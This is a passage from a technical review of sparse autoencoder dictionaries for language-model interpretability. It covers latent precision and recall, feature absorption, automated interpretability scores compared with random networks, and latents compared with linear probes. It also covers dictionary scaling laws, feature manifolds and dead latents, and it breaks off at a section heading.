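The F1 score combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for something close to precision, and "sensitivity" for recall. In medical statistics, specificity means the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative. For a rare concept, high specificity in this sense is much easier to achieve than high precision. Suppose a concept occurs on 100 of a million tokens, and a latent fires on all 100 and on one in a thousand of the others. Its specificity in the medical sense is 99.9%, but its precision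 is only about 9%, because about 1,000 of its 1,100 firings are on tokens without the concept.

### What Anthropic measured on Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues closely examined four latents, those for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They chose these because they were straightforward to interpret, and say that the four are not representative of the whole dictionary. For each latent, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations from the dictionary's training data on a scale from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the whole context) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text on which the latent fired). The team also checked some ratings by hand.

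Strong activations consistently fitted the descriptions, and weak ones fitted less well. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on similar bridges and other monuments, and the transit latent fires weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts. Templeton and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may use activation strength to represent confidence, that the dictionary may separate concepts imperfectly, or that the label may be slightly wrong.

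They were not very worried about the weak activations, because the strongest ones affect the model's output most. They had also found that rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. This is a fair defence of steering experiments, which set latents to high values, but it is less helpful for detection, because a higher threshold also misses more real cases.

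Anthropic has much less evidence on recall. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure rigorously because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. A latent may also represent something narrower than its label, and so seem to miss examples that were never part of its concept. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in each language. But these sentences are all central examples of the concept, which a latent is least likely to miss.

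Templeton and colleagues tested a latent for errors in code more thoroughly, by varying the input. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it is not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid arguments. The team did not establish that the latent covers every coding error, and they suspect that many other latents represent other kinds of error.

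Claude 3 Opus described 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then used each description to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents. Random latents also scored higher than random neurons on the 0 to 3 scale. These results support the claim that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but they don't show that a typical latent is as precise as the four selected ones.

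### A replication on Llama

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's main demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B. They used the narrower residual-stream dictionaries from *Llama Scope*, one for each of the 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had labelled the latents based on their activations.

An open-model counterpart to the Golden Gate Bridge latent is a layer 18 latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". In a paragraph about a café, it fired on "coffee", "espresso" and related words, but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". It also fired on German and Japanese translations of the paragraph.

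To reproduce the specificity test, Ronge and colleagues wrote a few sentences for each of Anthropic's four ratings. A sentence about quantum fluctuations represented a rating of 0, and one about a cappuccino in a coffeehouse represented a 3. The latent's average and maximum activations both rose with each rating. At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues had worked in the opposite direction, starting from passages on which a latent fired and checking whether the concept was present. The replication therefore provides little evidence about precision, because a latent could pass Ronge and colleagues' test and still fire on thousands of unrelated passages in a large corpus.

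Basic steering also worked. Turning up the coffee latent changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from one about margaritas to one about coffee. Turning the latent down removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It made the output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

Ronge and colleagues then looked at whether these results generalize. Three more abstract latents, for regret, hypothetical statements and lists, behaved as their labels suggested. Others did not:

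- A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead.
- A latent labelled as being about Morocco also fires on "morsel" and "morals".
- A latent for exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fires on photographic exposure.
- A latent for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fires after "cup of" or "drank", even when the next word is "poison". It doesn't fire on the word "coffee" by itself.

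These are mainly failures of the labels. The "coff" latent responds to and changes things consistently, but o4-mini described it wrongly. A latent for a word fragment is also less surprising in layer 29 of 32 than in the middle of the model, since late layers are close to the prediction of the next token. The wrong label is still a problem for anyone who relies on it, because a reader who sees "references to coffee" would not expect the latent to involve coffins.

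Near-duplicate latents are another difficulty. Layer 18 has five latents with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured how strongly all five latents responded to each list. If the labels marked real differences, each latent should have responded more strongly to its own list than to the other four. Only two of the five did, and chance would give one on average. The latents may still differ in ways the labels don't describe.

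Steering was also unreliable. Slightly turning up a latent for tennis changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a higher setting produced tennis. A latent for the health effects of coffee made the model mention coffee at a strength of 5 and tea at 6, and by 8 its grammar had begun to deteriorate. Turning up a latent for pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird.

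These steering failures are weak evidence. The researchers fixed the random seed and show one continuation of up to 70 tokens for each setting. A small change to the model's probabilities can lead to a different continuation, so soccer may have appeared by chance. Checking this would take many samples at each strength. The strengths are also not comparable with Anthropic's, because Templeton and colleagues set latents to multiples of their maximum activation, while Ronge and colleagues describe the strength in their appendix as a multiplier on the latent's direction.

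The closer tests cover about twenty latents out of roughly a million in the 32 dictionaries. Ronge and colleagues also tested all the latents with "coffee" in their labels, more than 150, on a list of coffee words. They acknowledge that their examples are not representative, but argue that even a few easily found failures are cause for concern in a safety-critical tool. That is a good argument against trusting a latent based on its label, but it does not show how common the failures are. Anthropic had not claimed that every latent was cleanly interpretable.

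### Absorption

Some missed cases have a systematic cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the first letter of a word, a concept with an indisputable answer. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to give the first letters of words and recorded the residual stream at each word. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter. These simple classifiers each learn one direction in the activations from labelled examples.

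None of the Gemma Scope dictionaries had latents that matched the probes. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0.

In one layer 3 dictionary, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe for S classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

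Chanin and colleagues checked that the model uses this information. Setting latent 1085, the "short" latent, to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, and no other latent had a comparable effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the S component from the latent's direction beforehand, so the "short" latent had absorbed the "starts with S" feature.

The reason is the same pressure for sparsity that causes splitting. Let $d_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $d_2$ the direction for everything else about "short", both of length one and at right angles. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the degree of absorption. The encoder of the S latent looks for $d_1-\delta d_2$, and the decoder direction of the "short" latent is $d_2+\delta d_1$. On an ordinary S word, the activation vector is $d_1$ and only the S latent fires, at strength 1. On "short", the vector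 is $d_1+d_2$, the S latent fires at 1 − δ, and the "short" latent fires at 1:

$$\hat{x}=(1-\delta)\,d_1+(d_2+\delta d_1)=d_1+d_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for any δ, but the sum of the activations is 2 − δ. Training with an L1 penalty therefore favours δ = 1, where the S latent does not fire on "short". The penalty used for Sonnet multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, which makes the total $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This total still falls steadily, from 2 with no absorption to 1.41 with full absorption, so the training of Anthropic's dictionaries also favoured absorption.

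Absorption also occurs in experiments with artificial data. A dictionary with four latents recovered four independent features exactly, but when Chanin and colleagues made one feature occur only alongside another, the dictionary absorbed the more general one. Absorption was partial when the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time. The general latent still fired when both features were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

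To measure absorption in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find the latents that together identify the letter, adding another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each word, estimate how much switching off each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter, compared with the average for the other letters.
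4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. This rate probably underestimates the problem because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The metric also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has moved the spelling information to a later token by about layer 18.

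Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested. These included the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and their own dictionaries for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, which cover both L1 and TopK training. Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries and had no obvious pattern by layer. Anthropic's dictionaries for Sonnet are far wider than any in the study, which would suggest more absorption. But they have up to 300 latents active per token, so they may also be less sparse than most, which would suggest less.

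Matryoshka and tree-structured dictionaries have since reduced absorption on the first-letter task, and Dorrell's proof extends the theoretical argument to any optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty. Spelling is unusually easy to test, though, because every word has a known first letter. A concept like deception has no such ready-made labels, so a latent could miss a whole category of cases without anyone noticing.

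### Automated scores and random networks

A dictionary has too many latents for people to check by hand, so researchers have a language model do it. The model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description. It then uses the description to make predictions about other passages, and the accuracy of the predictions is the latent's score. There are three common versions:

- In simulation, the model predicts the latent's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
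- In detection, it picks out the passages that contain a token on which the latent fires.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the latent really fires on the marked tokens.

Researchers often report detection and fuzzing results as an AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random true case above a random false one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

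These scores are poor at revealing absorption because the passages on which a latent does not fire are usually a random sample, and few of them will contain a rare exception like "short". Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a dictionary's average score can also mislead. The average would be excellent even if most latents each fired on one particular pair of words and a few uninterpretable latents did nearly all the reconstruction. The researchers recommend also weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

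A more basic problem is that an untrained network can also get good scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with three randomised versions: the model before training, one with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance, and one randomised the same way except that it kept the learned token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input). As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, which destroys any link between a token and its representation.

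The researchers sampled 100 latents from each dictionary and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score them. For the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, in which automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

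One possible explanation is that random layers preserve much of the structure in their input. If an activation vector is a sparse sum of directions, $x=Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$. The directions change but the sparse coefficients $z$ do not, so dictionary learning can still recover the new directions. Each token starts as its own fixed vector, and even a random network preserves enough of that vector for a latent to respond to the token.

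The latents from random networks are simple, and some, such as those for "trainers", "papers" and "tasks", are very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers have more abstract features. In the randomised models, it tended to stay low. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

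Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that dictionaries learn something from training, not that they learn nothing. *SAEBench* (2025) supports this narrower claim. On Pythia-1B, dictionaries for the trained model did significantly better than those for the random model on most tests that use labelled data, especially classification with a few latents. The comparison is uneven, because ordinary probes reach 94% accuracy on the trained model and only 84% on the random one. The random model's dictionaries did better on one test, which measures whether removing a concept's latents disrupts only the probe for that concept. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that latents from a random GPT-2 can also get high detection scores but do not recur in dictionaries trained with different seeds.

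The random-network result weakens Anthropic's comparison between latents and neurons more than it weakens Anthropic's individual examples. Latents can be easier to describe than neurons simply because many of them track single tokens. Single-token tracking can't explain a latent that fires on coding errors in three programming languages but not on the same typo in English.

### Latents compared with linear probes

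If a dictionary contains the model's own concepts, a few latents should be enough to detect an important concept. In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in user requests, using layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as counting its words. The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and tasks that were not in the training set.

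Latents did worse on this test than a linear probe on the residual stream, which had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompts. The team had expected latents to do well, because a classifier with only a few concepts has less room to pick up accidental patterns. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 latents could, and worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompts. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

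Part of the reason is that the dictionaries lose information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction instead of the real activations, its score fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts but by less than 0.002 on familiar ones. Most of the lost information therefore mattered only on unfamiliar prompts, and ordinary measures of reconstruction quality would not reveal this.

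The result could mean that Gemma represents harmful intent as a single concept that the dictionary failed to find. It could also mean that harmful intent is a mixture of many concepts, which a probe can combine because it learns from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, but concluded that either way the dictionaries were not the right tool for this task. They decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but stressed that they did not consider the autoencoders useless.

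Other studies have mostly found the same. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared latents with other methods on a wide range of classification datasets. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, latents rarely did better, and mainly when many labels were wrong or possibly when data was scarce. A post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how promising results for latents repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline. Anthropic reported a slight advantage for latents in detecting misuse of biology, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues found that using the highest activation helped little on their own task, and suspect that a probe able to combine information from several tokens would do as well.

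The comparison leaves out one use of latents, which is finding patterns nobody was looking for. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. Early in the project, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests was a detector of question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from what the latents had revealed. But Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets, so even this advantage may be small.

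## Scaling laws for dictionaries

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a system's error changes with its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Most are power laws, in which each doubling of size cuts the error by the same percentage. Anthropic and OpenAI published scaling laws for their dictionaries. Open dictionaries are narrower than the companies' largest ones, so a law that held across models would help researchers judge whether an open dictionary lacks a feature only because it is too narrow.

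### Anthropic's law for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues had to decide how to split a compute budget between a wider dictionary and a longer training run. Training compute is proportional to the width times the number of training steps, so at a fixed budget a dictionary twice as wide gets half as many steps. They trained dictionaries with many combinations of width and steps and compared their training loss, which is the squared error plus the L1 penalty.

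With the best combination of width and training steps at each compute budget, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best width and number of steps also grew approximately as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. Since the budget is the product of width and steps, their exponents add up to one, so the exponent for width is above a half. With 100 times the compute, the best dictionary would be more than 10 times as wide and would train for fewer than 10 times as many steps. The team used this analysis to choose the training length of the 34M dictionary, but cautioned that the trend might change at larger budgets.

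The plots have no units, so outsiders can check the general shape of the scaling law but not its values. The loss also combines reconstruction error with an L1 penalty on activations, so a falling loss can mean better reconstruction, a lower penalty or both. In the San Francisco example, merging the city's direction into each landmark latent lowered the penalty and left the error at zero.

### OpenAI's law for GPT-4

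Gao and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by fixing the number of active latents, *k*, and measuring only the error, which they expressed as the share of variance left unexplained. For dictionaries trained until the error stopped improving noticeably, they fitted this formula, where *n* is the width and the logarithms are natural:

$$L(n,k)=\exp\left(\alpha+\beta_k\ln k+\beta_n\ln n+\gamma\ln k\,\ln n\right)+\exp\left(\zeta+\eta\ln k\right)$$

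The first term is the error that a wider dictionary can remove. The second does not depend on *n*, so the total error cannot fall below it at any width.

| Coefficient | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| α | −0.50 | Sets the overall size of the removable error |
| β_k | 0.26 | Raises the removable error as *k* grows, but γ outweighs it in any dictionary with more than about 500 latents |
| β_n | −0.017 | Lowers the error slightly as *n* grows |
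| γ | −0.042 | Makes extra width more useful when more latents are active |
| ζ | −1.32 | Sets the overall height of the floor |
| η | −0.085 | Lowers the floor slowly as *k* grows |

For *k* = 32, ln *k* is 3.466. The exponent on *n* is −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.466, or −0.1626. The factor in front is exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466), or 1.494, and the floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466), or 0.199. The formula becomes:

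$$L(n,32)=1.494\,n^{-0.1626}+0.199$$

At *k* = 32, the error is 0.157 + 0.199 = 0.356 with about 1 million latents (2²⁰) and 0.100 + 0.199 = 0.299 with about 16 million (2²⁴). Making the dictionary 16 times as wide removes about a third of the first term, but only a sixth of the total error. The second term, which does not shrink with width, makes up two-thirds of what remains. Halving the first term would take a dictionary about 70 times as wide. Using more latents per token is far more effective. With 1 million latents and *k* = 128, the formula gives an error of 0.277, lower than with 16 million latents at *k* = 32.

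The figure for 16 million latents is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues left their largest dictionary, which had not converged, out of this series.

They were not sure beforehand that there should be an error floor, but including one made the fits substantially better. They suggest the floor exists because activations contain something other than sparse directions. In the extreme case, this is unstructured noise, which has no recurring directions for a dictionary to learn, so extra latents barely help. The height of the floor is less certain than its existence. A separate fit of error against training compute levels off at 0.09, while the joint formula has a floor of 0.157 even at *k* = 512.

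The law also depends on the language model. Among models that shared GPT-4's architecture, larger ones needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width grew. This is probably because a larger model represents more concepts, and more of them at once, so 32 directions leave more of each activation unexplained. The GPT-4 coefficients therefore can't predict the error of a dictionary for Gemma or Llama.

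### How common a concept must be to get a latent

Neither law predicts which concepts a dictionary will contain. Templeton and colleagues studied this separately, starting with the boroughs of London. Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34M dictionary.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" searched for a concept by giving Sonnet a short prompt that named it and taking the five latents with the highest activations on the last token. Sonnet described what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. For Richard Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists" would not count, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would make it just pass. The test would miss a borough latent that ranked sixth, so the true share of boroughs with a latent could be somewhat above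 60%.

The team then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept was as likely as not to have a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

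Only about 12 million of the 34M dictionary's latents are live, so its threshold is roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. For the 1M dictionary, the threshold is about one in a million. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

Templeton and colleagues point out several weaknesses. Searching for a name also finds other uses of the word, as with the element lead. The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, so the rule could reflect either how well the language model learned a concept or how often the concept appeared in the dictionary's training text. A dictionary can also represent a concept through a combination of latents even if none is specific to it.

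No published study appears to have tested the rule on an open language model. The closest evidence comes from image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that a dictionary trained on bird photographs had no latent for purple underparts, and attributes this to how few of the photographs show them. This fits the rule, but one missing concept can't establish a threshold.

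A proper test of the rule looks feasible because *Llama Scope* used a public text collection, SlimPajama, in which researchers could count how often each concept occurs. If the rule holds, the frequency thresholds for *Llama Scope*'s two dictionary widths should be near one in 33,000 tokens and one in 131,000. Researchers could also train new dictionaries on text that leaves out a concept the model knows well, which would separate the effect of the model's exposure to the concept from that of the dictionary's.

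### Width and training data in open models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI directly compared an open model with a closed one. The number of tokens needed for convergence grew with dictionary width $n$ roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. At these rates, a dictionary 16 times as wide would need about 5.3 times as many tokens for GPT-2 small and 6.1 times as many for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues describe the individual fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a few learning rates. The two exponents may therefore not really differ.

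The trend can't continue indefinitely, because at some width latents would receive almost no training signal. If a dictionary is 16 times as wide but is trained on only six times as many tokens, the average latent is active on well under half as many tokens. Templeton and colleagues instead suggest that data should grow in proportion to the number of features, assuming that a dictionary needs a fixed number of examples of each concept. Both could be right if the average error stops improving before the rarest latents have formed.

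Lieberum and colleagues confirmed in their Gemma Scope series that extra width lowers the error at a given L0, and *Llama Scope* reports the same for its two widths at layers 7, 15 and 23. But neither comparison is a good test of OpenAI's formula. With *k* fixed, the formula has three unknowns (a factor, an exponent and a floor), so it can fit the results from *Llama Scope*'s two widths whatever they are. The Gemma Scope series has enough widths, but its five widest dictionaries, from 33,000 to 524,000 latents, were all trained on 8 billion tokens, so the widest may have been further from convergence.

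*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) tested how much data dictionaries need by training four types on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. It compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens, and generally very close to the reference with 25 to 50 million.

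This result is partly due to a lenient measure, the share of prediction loss recovered relative to zeroed activations. In one ReLU dictionary with about 16,000 latents, the score rose only from 99.3% with 5 million tokens to 99.5% with 500 million. That dictionary also had about 1,300 latents active per token, which makes it easy to reconstruct the activations closely.

The dictionaries were also narrow, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. By Anthropic's rule, a concept just common enough to get a latent in the narrower one would occur about 300 times in 5 million tokens. A concept at the threshold for Sonnet's 34M dictionary would probably not occur at all. The study is good evidence that narrow dictionaries can reach low error with little data, but it doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI used more data than they needed.

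### What the remaining error consists of

The floor in OpenAI's formula comes from extrapolating a curve. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) directly examined the error in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries and tried to divide it into features that a wider dictionary could still learn and everything else.

Their method relies on the idea that a missing feature leaves a predictable error. If a dictionary has no latent for direction $d_j$, its error includes $f_j d_j$, where $f_j$ is the strength of that feature. When interference is low, $f_j$ is roughly the dot product $d_j\cdot x$, so the combined error from missing features is roughly a linear function of the activation:

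$$x-\hat{x}\;\approx\;\sum_{j\ \text{missing}}(d_j\cdot x)\,d_j$$

Engels and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict a dictionary's reconstruction error from the activation, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on another 97,000. They call the part it predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The linear part made up 15% to 72% of the variance in the error. Its share was smaller in wider dictionaries and in those with more active latents.

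At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, nonlinear error stayed about the same at every dictionary width when L0 was held fixed. Adding latents reduced only the linear part of the error. In the other layers studied, nonlinear error fell somewhat as width grew, though those layers have fewer dictionaries to compare.

Further tests suggested that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind. A new dictionary trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Replacing the encoder with a stronger search for the best activations lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause. The nonlinear part still affects the model's behaviour,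 since both kinds of error worsened its predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

Engels and colleagues also fitted a power law with a floor to the layer 20 dictionaries, at an L0 of about 60. This fit is the closest open counterpart to OpenAI's formula. Its floor was higher than the constant nonlinear error. The fit supports OpenAI's finding that width alone can't remove all the error, but it also relies on extrapolation, and undertrained wide dictionaries could flatten the curve in the same way as a true floor.

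### Curved features

Feature manifolds are one kind of structure that dictionaries may handle badly. A feature manifold is a feature that occupies a curved set of points in several dimensions. For example, a model could place the days of the week around a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out how such features could affect scaling in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*.

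They begin with ordinary features, each with a single direction. When a feature occurs, the loss is 1 if the dictionary has no latent for it and a smaller value λ if it has one. A dictionary with *N* latents does best by covering the *N* most frequent features. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where this α is unrelated to the one in OpenAI's formula. The loss from the features left out is then approximately

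$$\int_N^\infty i^{-(1+\alpha)}\,di=\frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

which is a power law. This would explain why a dictionary's total loss falls smoothly even though each concept either has a latent or does not. It also fits Anthropic's observation that dictionaries learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

Manifolds affect how dictionaries scale because a single manifold can use many latents. When Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points around a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, and levelled off only after dozens of latents. A wide dictionary might therefore use its extra latents for a few common manifolds and still have none for rare concepts.

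To see when this happens, they assume that the loss on a feature with $m$ latents falls as $m^{-\beta}$. If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary's width, $N$. If β is smaller, that number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 10 times as wide covers only about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single manifold, a dictionary with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. The loss follows a power law in both cases, so a smooth loss curve doesn't distinguish them.

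Michaud and colleagues ranked Gemma Scope latents by how often they fire and found that frequency fell with rank, with exponents of −0.74 in a dictionary of 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one of 32,000. They take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. That appears to be a mistake, because they define the exponent as −(1 + α), which makes α negative. They also warn that absorption and combined features could make the latents' frequencies differ from those of the underlying features.

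Other evidence suggests that the problem may be small, though Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. When the synthetic manifolds varied in strength as well as position, which the researchers consider more realistic, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. If latents were crowding onto manifolds in Gemma Scope, many of them should point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. In some dictionaries, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the one dictionary the team examined closely, all those neighbours were dead.

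Manifolds may also make the law differ between layers. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that OpenAI fitted its formula at a single layer and argues that manifold structure predicts how scaling changes from layer to layer.

### Lower error and better features

A dictionary of unlimited width could reach low error by having a latent for every possible activation, so Gao and colleagues also tested their GPT-2 dictionaries in other ways. Wider dictionaries generally had single latents that were better at sorting examples in 61 classification tasks. Removing a latent also affected fewer of the model's possible next tokens, and short patterns of tokens described the latents better. Increasing *k* lowered the error and, up to a point, improved the first two measures, but it made latents harder to describe with token patterns. In GPT-4, where the widest dictionary had 16 million latents, many features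 still fired on passages with no single clear meaning.

The classification result has not held up consistently. When Leask and colleagues tested single latents from their own GPT-2 dictionaries on eight datasets, width had a complicated effect that varied by dataset. Choosing the best latent also favours wide dictionaries, because they offer more candidates. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* measured this effect using untrained dictionaries for image models. The untrained dictionaries' scores for matching human-labelled concepts rose steadily from 128 latents to 4,096. With this baseline subtracted, the score for BatchTopK dictionaries peaked at 512 latents and then fell, while the score for TopK dictionaries rose until about 2,048. Some of the improvement that Gao and colleagues saw may also come from having more latents to choose from.

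More training data did not reliably improve features either. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on less data often had less absorption than the 500-million-token reference, and in several settings their latents got higher automated interpretability scores. But the match between individual latents and those in the reference kept improving with more data.

Ghosh and colleagues tested how the choice of data affects reconstruction and interpretability by comparing random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as far apart as possible. The spread-out samples contained more unusually large activations. They led to higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction.

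## Latents that never fire and latents that fire constantly

The width of a dictionary overstates its useful size if many of its latents never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent in their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries as dead if it never fired on 10 million tokens at the end of training. About 2% of latents were dead in the 1M dictionary, 35% in the 4M dictionary and 65% in the 34M dictionary. The 34M dictionary is eight times as wide as the 4M one but has only about four times as many live latents (12 million compared with 2.7 million).

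At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues used the same definition and found that only 7% of latents were dead in their widest dictionary for GPT-4, which has 16M latents. The remaining 15 million or more outnumber the live latents in Anthropic's widest dictionary, which is twice as wide. OpenAI's low rate depended on measures to prevent dead latents. Without these measures, up to 90% of latents died in tests on GPT-2 small.

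### How latents die

Latents often die partway through training, and once they stop firing they rarely recover. Training changes a latent by following the gradient of the loss, and an inactive latent has no gradient. Let $w_i$ be the encoder weights of latent *i*, and $z_i$ its value before σ is applied. The gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i}=-2f_i\,(x-\hat{x})\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}=-2\,\sigma'(z_i)\,\big(d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})\big)\,x$$

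When a latent is off, both $f_i$ and the slope $\sigma'(z_i)$ are zero, so neither its direction nor its encoder weights change. If it is off for every token in the training data, it stays off unless a change elsewhere in the dictionary switches it back on.

One countermeasure is to start each latent with its encoder weights pointing in the same direction as its decoder direction. Researchers call this transposed or tied initialisation. To see why it helps, suppose only one latent fires, at strength *f*, and its direction *d* has length one. The squared error is then

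$$\lVert x-fd\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2-2f\,(d\cdot x)+f^2$$

If the encoder uses the same direction, then $f=d\cdot x$ and firing lowers the error by $f^2$. If the encoder uses an unrelated random direction, $d\cdot x$ is about zero on average, so firing raises the error by about $f^2$. Training would then push the latent towards never firing before it had learned anything useful.

Gao and colleagues combined this initialisation with an auxiliary loss. During training, they flagged latents that had not fired for a set period, typically 10 million tokens. They then trained the flagged latents with the highest values, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the main reconstruction. This gave dead latents a gradient again. The auxiliary loss had a small weight, typically 1/32, and increased computation by about 10%. With either countermeasure, the number of dead latents in GPT-2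 small generally rose early in training and then fell.

*Llama Scope* did not use an auxiliary loss because dead latents were rarely a problem. It used transposed initialisation for its sparse autoencoders and gradually reduced *k*, the number of active latents per token, from 4,096 (the dimension of the residual stream) to 50 over the first tenth of training. In earlier runs with *k* fixed from the start, some latents did not fire until halfway through training.

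Gemma Scope's training also began with weak sparsity pressure. Lieberum and colleagues raised the sparsity coefficient from zero to its full value over the first 10,000 steps. Those steps covered about 41 million tokens, or 1% of their shortest training runs.

### How long a latent must stay silent to count as dead

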